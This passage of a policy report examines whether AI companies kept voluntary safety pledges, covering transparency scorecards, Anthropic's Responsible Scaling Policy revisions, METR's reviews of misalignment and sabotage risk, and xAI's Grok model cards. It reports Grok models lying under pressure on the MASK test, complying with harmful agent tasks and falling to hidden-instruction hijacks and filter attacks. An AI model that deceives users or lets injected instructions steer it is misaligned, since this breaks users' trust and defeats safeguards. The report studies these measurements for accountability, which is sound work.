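| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same zero as one that barely guards them. The secrecy may be justified, because a description of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the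 security points, so the others could probably disclose more.

Some of the points were also easy to earn. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and related measures, but half the signatories made no models that produce audio or images and so met these indicators automatically. That gave each of them four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were vague.

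The study does not measure what companies would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Part of their search went back to the start of 2023, so some of the actions they credited may predate the commitments. Estimating the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

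### Who published a Seoul framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed frameworks when they signed at Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Four more companies later joined the original 16. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 companies had published frameworks (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same 12 in late 2025.

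| First framework | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| After the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Only a partial equivalent | IBM, Samsung | |
| None | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. xAI had only a draft at the deadline, and its full framework dates from August 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported shortly after the Paris summit that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

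Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) had listed Z.ai's framework as published, so the count of published frameworks depends partly on what a rater accepts as one. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

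The timing suggests that the Seoul promise led some companies to publish. Seven of the original signatories produced their first framework, or a draft of one, in the nine months between the promise and the deadline, and METR's count then stopped rising. Some may have been preparing for European regulation anyway. The companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up. By 2026 California law required large developers to publish frameworks, so more recent documents are weaker evidence of the effect of voluntary promises.

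A published framework can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its peers would have scored 51%.

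Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul commitments included setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This looks like a breach of the Seoul promise to explain changes. Such a breach is easier to check than most, because checking requires only the old text, the new text and the company's announcement.

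### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on more than their frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it.

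| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

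These revisions matter because the Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but they do not show that any company released a model it had promised to hold back. Anyone can check the revisions by comparing the old and new frameworks, so this finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than the letter grades do.

The grades involve a lot of judgement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that the panel agreed or was divided. Between the two editions in the table, one company's grade rose and four fell, but the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and safety incidents.

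Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator in the index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers build in their own safety controls.

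Grades can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

### Whether being scored changes disclosure

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, though few had been interested at first. But xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026, and a company can answer a survey without changing anything else.

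The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence because it records what companies disclosed across three editions. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it partly to encourage developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, to share more. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored developers on 100 indicators.

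| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Companies that submitted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | None requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 7 |

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same indicators. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company scored in both years disclosed something new. Since companies wrote these reports for the index, the index almost certainly prompted much of the new disclosure.

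Some of that disclosure was easy, as when several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. The average also rose partly because the group of companies changed. The researchers had contacted 19 developers, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and the five that submitted no report may have expected low scores.

The later fall from 58 to 40.7 is harder to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers had made some of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore score lower in the second. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* nevertheless describes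 the change as a decline in transparency.

Disclosure did decline in some respects. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. The number of companies submitting reports halved, even though the researchers contacted 23 companies, up from 19. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

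Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while the scores of Google, Anthropic and Amazon fell by between 2 and 6. Mistral had stopped submitting reports, so the researchers may have missed information it would have given them. Meta did submit a report, so its fall can't be explained that way. The new indicators may have suited some companies better than others, but Meta probably also disclosed less than it could have.

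Companies still responded when the researchers contacted them directly. After seeing their provisional scores in 2025, they corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. Some of this was new information, and some was material the researchers had overlooked.

Scoring companies therefore seems to increase disclosure among those that agree to take part, but the gains could be lost. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and OpenAI, all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

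Scorecards can also influence companies indirectly. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a similar index for technology and telecommunications companies. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. If such effects are large, comparing a company's scores from year to year would miss much of what a scorecard achieves.

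### Publication, text and practice

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, but has not published a Seoul framework for severe risks. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' White House study but fifth of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions. These results are compatible because the scorecards measure different things. The White House study and the transparency index mostly measure whether a company has published certain information. Stelling and colleagues measure the quality of a framework's text. The AI Safety Index covers both, along with some evidence of what companies do in practice.

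Evidence about what companies do in practice often comes from the companies themselves. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's safety framework as "substantially implemented", citing xAI's answer to its survey. In the next edition, for which xAI submitted no answers, the institute changed the listing to "in progress". Meta, which did answer in 2026, went from an unclear status to "substantially implemented". Neither change shows that the company did anything differently. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. These ratings therefore rely on self-attestation, which proved very unreliable among defence contractors.

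Tests of the models are better evidence, and the Future of Life Institute uses several, including Stanford benchmarks that measure how models respond to harmful requests. A company can't improve those results by rewriting its policy, but it might train a model to do well on a known test without making the model much safer in ordinary use.

Companies' own admissions can also be useful evidence. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI's staff were therefore already using the model before the testers had finished checking it for serious dangers.

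## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. It has also published a log of the changes and its own judgement of whether the policy changed what the company did. Outsiders can therefore follow a conditional commitment from its first wording to the point where the company decided it could not keep that commitment on its own. But Anthropic wrote most of this record, and outsiders have been able to check only parts of it.

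| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible testing rules, and a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; new public goals and Risk Reports |
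| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for a company trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the research threshold |

### The original promise

Under the original policy, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a specified level of ability, the company had to have the matching safeguards ready or pause. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

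In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, so that staff would work harder on a safeguard if the next launch depended on it. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months.

The commitment to pause had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the early versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

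### Four shortfalls and a new text

In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter during the first year. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on the policy's web page:

- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It changed the tasks in a test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step.
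- In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of these shortfalls, so the admissions count in the company's favour. But Anthropic dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. Someone who checked only for compliance with the current version could find fewer breaches in 2025 even if the testing had not improved.

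### The safeguards that Anthropic built

The best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct is a set of classifiers. These AI systems screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with ASL-3. In October 2024 it published a plan that included the classifiers, access controls, later review of conversations, and quick fixes for "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). It activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

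Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, and Anthropic pays people who find serious jailbreaks. Outsiders have no similar way to test the other half of ASL-3, which protects model weights from theft.

Anthropic published its plan before it activated the safeguards, which fits its claim that the policy led it to build them. However, a company worried about blame for a biological attack would have had good reason to build classifiers without the policy. Some rivals have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic credits its own example, but companies with very capable models might build them whatever they have promised.

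In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

### A narrower standard in the month it took effect

On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could now meet the standard even if it could not stop a skilled engineer from copying a model's weights.

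Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through a stolen copy. It also argued that the main danger from AI that automates research was sabotage inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

These arguments may be right, but they applied equally six weeks earlier, when Anthropic issued version 2.1 without the change. Perhaps, while preparing to activate the standard, staff compared the text with their security and found a requirement they could not meet, or did not think worth meeting. Version 2.1 had also dropped a promise, to define the tests for each new safety level by the time the company developed models at the previous level.

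Anthropic explained both changes in its public log, as the Seoul commitments require. Readers can compare the old and new wording, but without inside access they can't tell whether the company's security met either version.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

| Part of the policy | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
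| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Commitment, with an exception for careless rivals | Commitment only in narrow cases that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections already in place | Commitment | Commitment |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| A case that the risks of AI automating research are acceptable | Commitment | Recommendation to the whole industry |
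| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals | None | Non-binding goals that Anthropic grades itself |
| Risk Reports every three to six months | None | Commitment |

Risk Reports cover the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some models that only its staff use, and explain why the company thinks it is justified in continuing. A company can admit in such a report that a risk is high and still go ahead. If Anthropic bases a decision to go ahead largely on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

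Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

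Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, says the strictest security level it defines is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This fits the five-quantity model's prediction that firms will rewrite promises when keeping them costs more than expected. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment, which it says it met "at reasonable costs". It expected the next levels to cost far more, and turned several of its commitments for those levels into recommendations before they came due.

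### The pressure to find that a capability is absent

Williams and Freund describe another argument for the rewrite, based on honesty, and refer readers to a long post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

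A decision two weeks before the rewrite shows how much room there was for this pressure. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case about the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which addressed some of the same issues.

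Declaring a threshold had fewer consequences for Anthropic under Version 3.0, but the evidence remained weak. The first Risk Report, also published in February, rated the risk from models automating research as very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. In a review published that May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. The miscount could easily have been a slip, but it matters more than usual because the sample was small and the error made the capability look less likely.

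### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized version 3.0 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected to the separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California law. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new version as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards.

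Other critics disagree with one another about how strong the original promise was. Some think Anthropic gave up a firm commitment. Others complain that the commitment was always weak and that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They argue that Anthropic had three options when it could not provide adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the extra danger from its models. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they think is the best of the three. But they also expect that losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn more criticism than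 publishing a worrying Risk Report.

Critics had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the commitment to pause had improved the company's reputation more than it had changed its conduct, at least at the higher thresholds.

Version 3.0 was a revision rather than a breach because, by Anthropic's account, the company changed the text before it reached the levels where the old safeguards would have been hardest to provide. That is little comfort to anyone who had relied on the promise. A commitment to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because it expected to be in that position.

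### Goals that the company grades itself

By April 2026 Anthropic had reported completing two Roadmap goals, which were to launch several ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on how keeping users' data for different periods could improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy to meet, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

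For a third, harder goal, Anthropic promised to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This is a good target by the standards of the field, because it had a date and a comparison that the automated system could have lost, but Anthropic itself ran the comparison and judged the result.

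The archive of past goals includes those that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified" as well as those it has completed, so a long archive doesn't necessarily show success. But the policy requires each Risk Report to discuss any goals the company failed to meet. It also says the company will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't achieve it, which still allows the company to weaken one for some other stated reason.

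Later versions of the policy both tightened and loosened its oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed the group entitled to a fully unredacted copy from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

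### What METR found with inside access

Anthropic published a trial version of its Risk Reports in October 2025, along with a review by METR. METR has since reviewed several more reports, although the policy did not yet require outside review.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

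METR had much better access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, which avoided the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, in which the plants paid their auditors. However, Anthropic still controlled what METR could publish.

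METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines many benchmarks. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers cannot fully check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

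The figure of 1.9 mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at double the normal rate of progress. In its public Risk Report that August, the company had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

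The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt, which readers needed to judge whether a threshold was near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

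### What doubling the rate of progress means

The threshold's wording changed three times in 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress.

Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical normal year in which computing power triples and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3).

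Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The speed-up in labour is then roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or about nine times in this example. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have run out. A company would therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress, which is the measure used in version 3.1.

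In July, version 3.4 added the requirement that AI be likely to accelerate progress even more if the trend continues. A company making steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if its progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. The change took effect a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. It may have been a sincere correction, but a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has considerable control over when it crosses.

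### What followed when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic announced the result on 2 November 2026 in documents for its planned sale of shares, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. METR published its findings three days later. The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models.

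METR's work may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have reached it independently. Either way, the company declared a threshold that it could have kept disputing, because METR's range was so wide. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid when less depends on the answer.

Relatively little depended on the threshold declaration, which mostly committed Anthropic to continue work already on its Roadmap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a company at this threshold to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks, and report on this work. Anthropic had started the security research by April and had declared the jailbreak goal complete in October.

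The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this is consistent with the filing, because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review. Another part of the policy lists outside review among the measures for this threshold without that condition, so the policy can be read either way.

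The commitment to delay is even narrower. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It also applies if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, usually with limited knowledge of its rivals.

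On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had dropped its general commitment to pause nine months earlier, but had now voluntarily done part of what that commitment described. Version 3.4 of the policy states that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it.

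Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic puts a new model on general sale, but not whether it is training stronger models or using them in its own research. The threshold for automated research concerns that internal use.

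## Release decisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic rewrote its promises before the most demanding ones came due. Critics have pointed to models that xAI, Google and OpenAI released while the disputed promises were still in force. The companies typically replied that the release was experimental, not at the frontier, or a new mode of an old model, or that a bad result did not matter for that product. They seldom said that they had met the promise in full.

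### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the maker of the Grok models had ready for the Paris summit, covered future models that the company had not begun to develop. xAI planned to update it within three months but missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished version is dated 20 August 2025.

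In the new text, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI made an unusually precise promise. Its criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test has 1,000 questions that pressure a model to state something false. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model about the mammoths in a neutral setting. If the model answers yes to the tourist but no in the neutral setting, the first answer counts as a lie.

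xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model built for programming. xAI released the model anyway.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified this by arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. xAI does not make that argument in the model card, which never mentions the threshold. It argues there that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledges that people could use it for general chat.

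AI Lab Watch, a small watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, spotted the breach. Its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) points out that the criterion made no exception for a model's abilities or intended use. The Information reported the breach about a month after the release. AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had not replied when it republished its post.

xAI did have a possible defence. Near the end of the framework, it allowed that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But the company did not cite this passage in the model card, and a limit that gives way whenever the company prefers the benefits is hardly a limit. On the plain wording, xAI broke its promise.

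The breach may not have made anyone much less safe. AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The test measures whether a model will lie when a prompt pushes it to, and a model with dangerous goals of its own could still behave well on it. AI Lab Watch also thought the 50% limit was far too high. These weaknesses make the case more useful as evidence about promises, because xAI chose the test and the limit itself and still did not hold back a product that failed.

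### What the other Grok model cards show

The later cards reveal a second result over the limit, which Gallagher's account leaves out.

| Model | Date of card | MASK dishonesty rate | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
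| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

Grok 4 Fast was a general-purpose model, so xAI could not use its argument about coding. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the dishonesty rate in non-reasoning mode only to 54%, and the version xAI sold had no such instruction. In its August framework, xAI had said that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. The company could argue that Grok 4 Fast was one system and passed in its main mode, but the framework did not say how to treat a model with two modes.

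xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) labels the 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking a dishonesty rate, so the model passed. LLM Stats' *MASK*, an online leaderboard, lists the same model at 0.510, which is the share of answers that were not dishonest (1 − 0.49 = 0.51). Gallagher instead calls the 49% an honesty rate, which would mean that the model lied about half the time or more and that xAI had broken its rule again.

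The 51% includes evasions and refusals as well as honest answers, because xAI's honesty score counts every response that isn't a lie. AI Lab Watch gives figures for the older Grok 2, which lied on 63% of questions, answered honestly on 14% and did something else on 23%. By xAI's formula, its honesty score would be 37%.

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed very narrowly. With 1,000 questions, a result of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. A careful company would have required the score to be below the limit by some margin.

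The drop to 27% is hard to interpret because the test changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with Grok 4 at 43%, the figure xAI had published for Grok 4 on the original test, so the two results may come from different versions of the test. Results got worse on two tests for which xAI had set no limit. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of harmful tasks in a test of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5%.

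xAI's other numerical promise was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In November 2025 its filter missed 3% of the biology questions, which is within the limit, but 20% when the questions came with a simple attack on the filter. The framework did not specify whether attacks counted. The filter was also only one layer of protection, since the model itself might refuse a question that got through. An outsider therefore can't tell whether xAI kept this promise, although it looks as precise as the first.

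xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote in December to comply with a new California law, kept both limits. The June 2026 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* dropped them. xAI now promises to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Given how poor a measure of danger MASK was, replacing it could have been an improvement, but xAI put no other number in its place.

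### When Google has to test again

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. It said the delay was because the first release was experimental. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

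Neither promise gave a number of days, so the dispute is about whether an experimental release counts. Members of the public could already use the model, and its risk doesn't depend on what the company calls it. Still, publishing a model card late is a much smaller failure than never publishing one.

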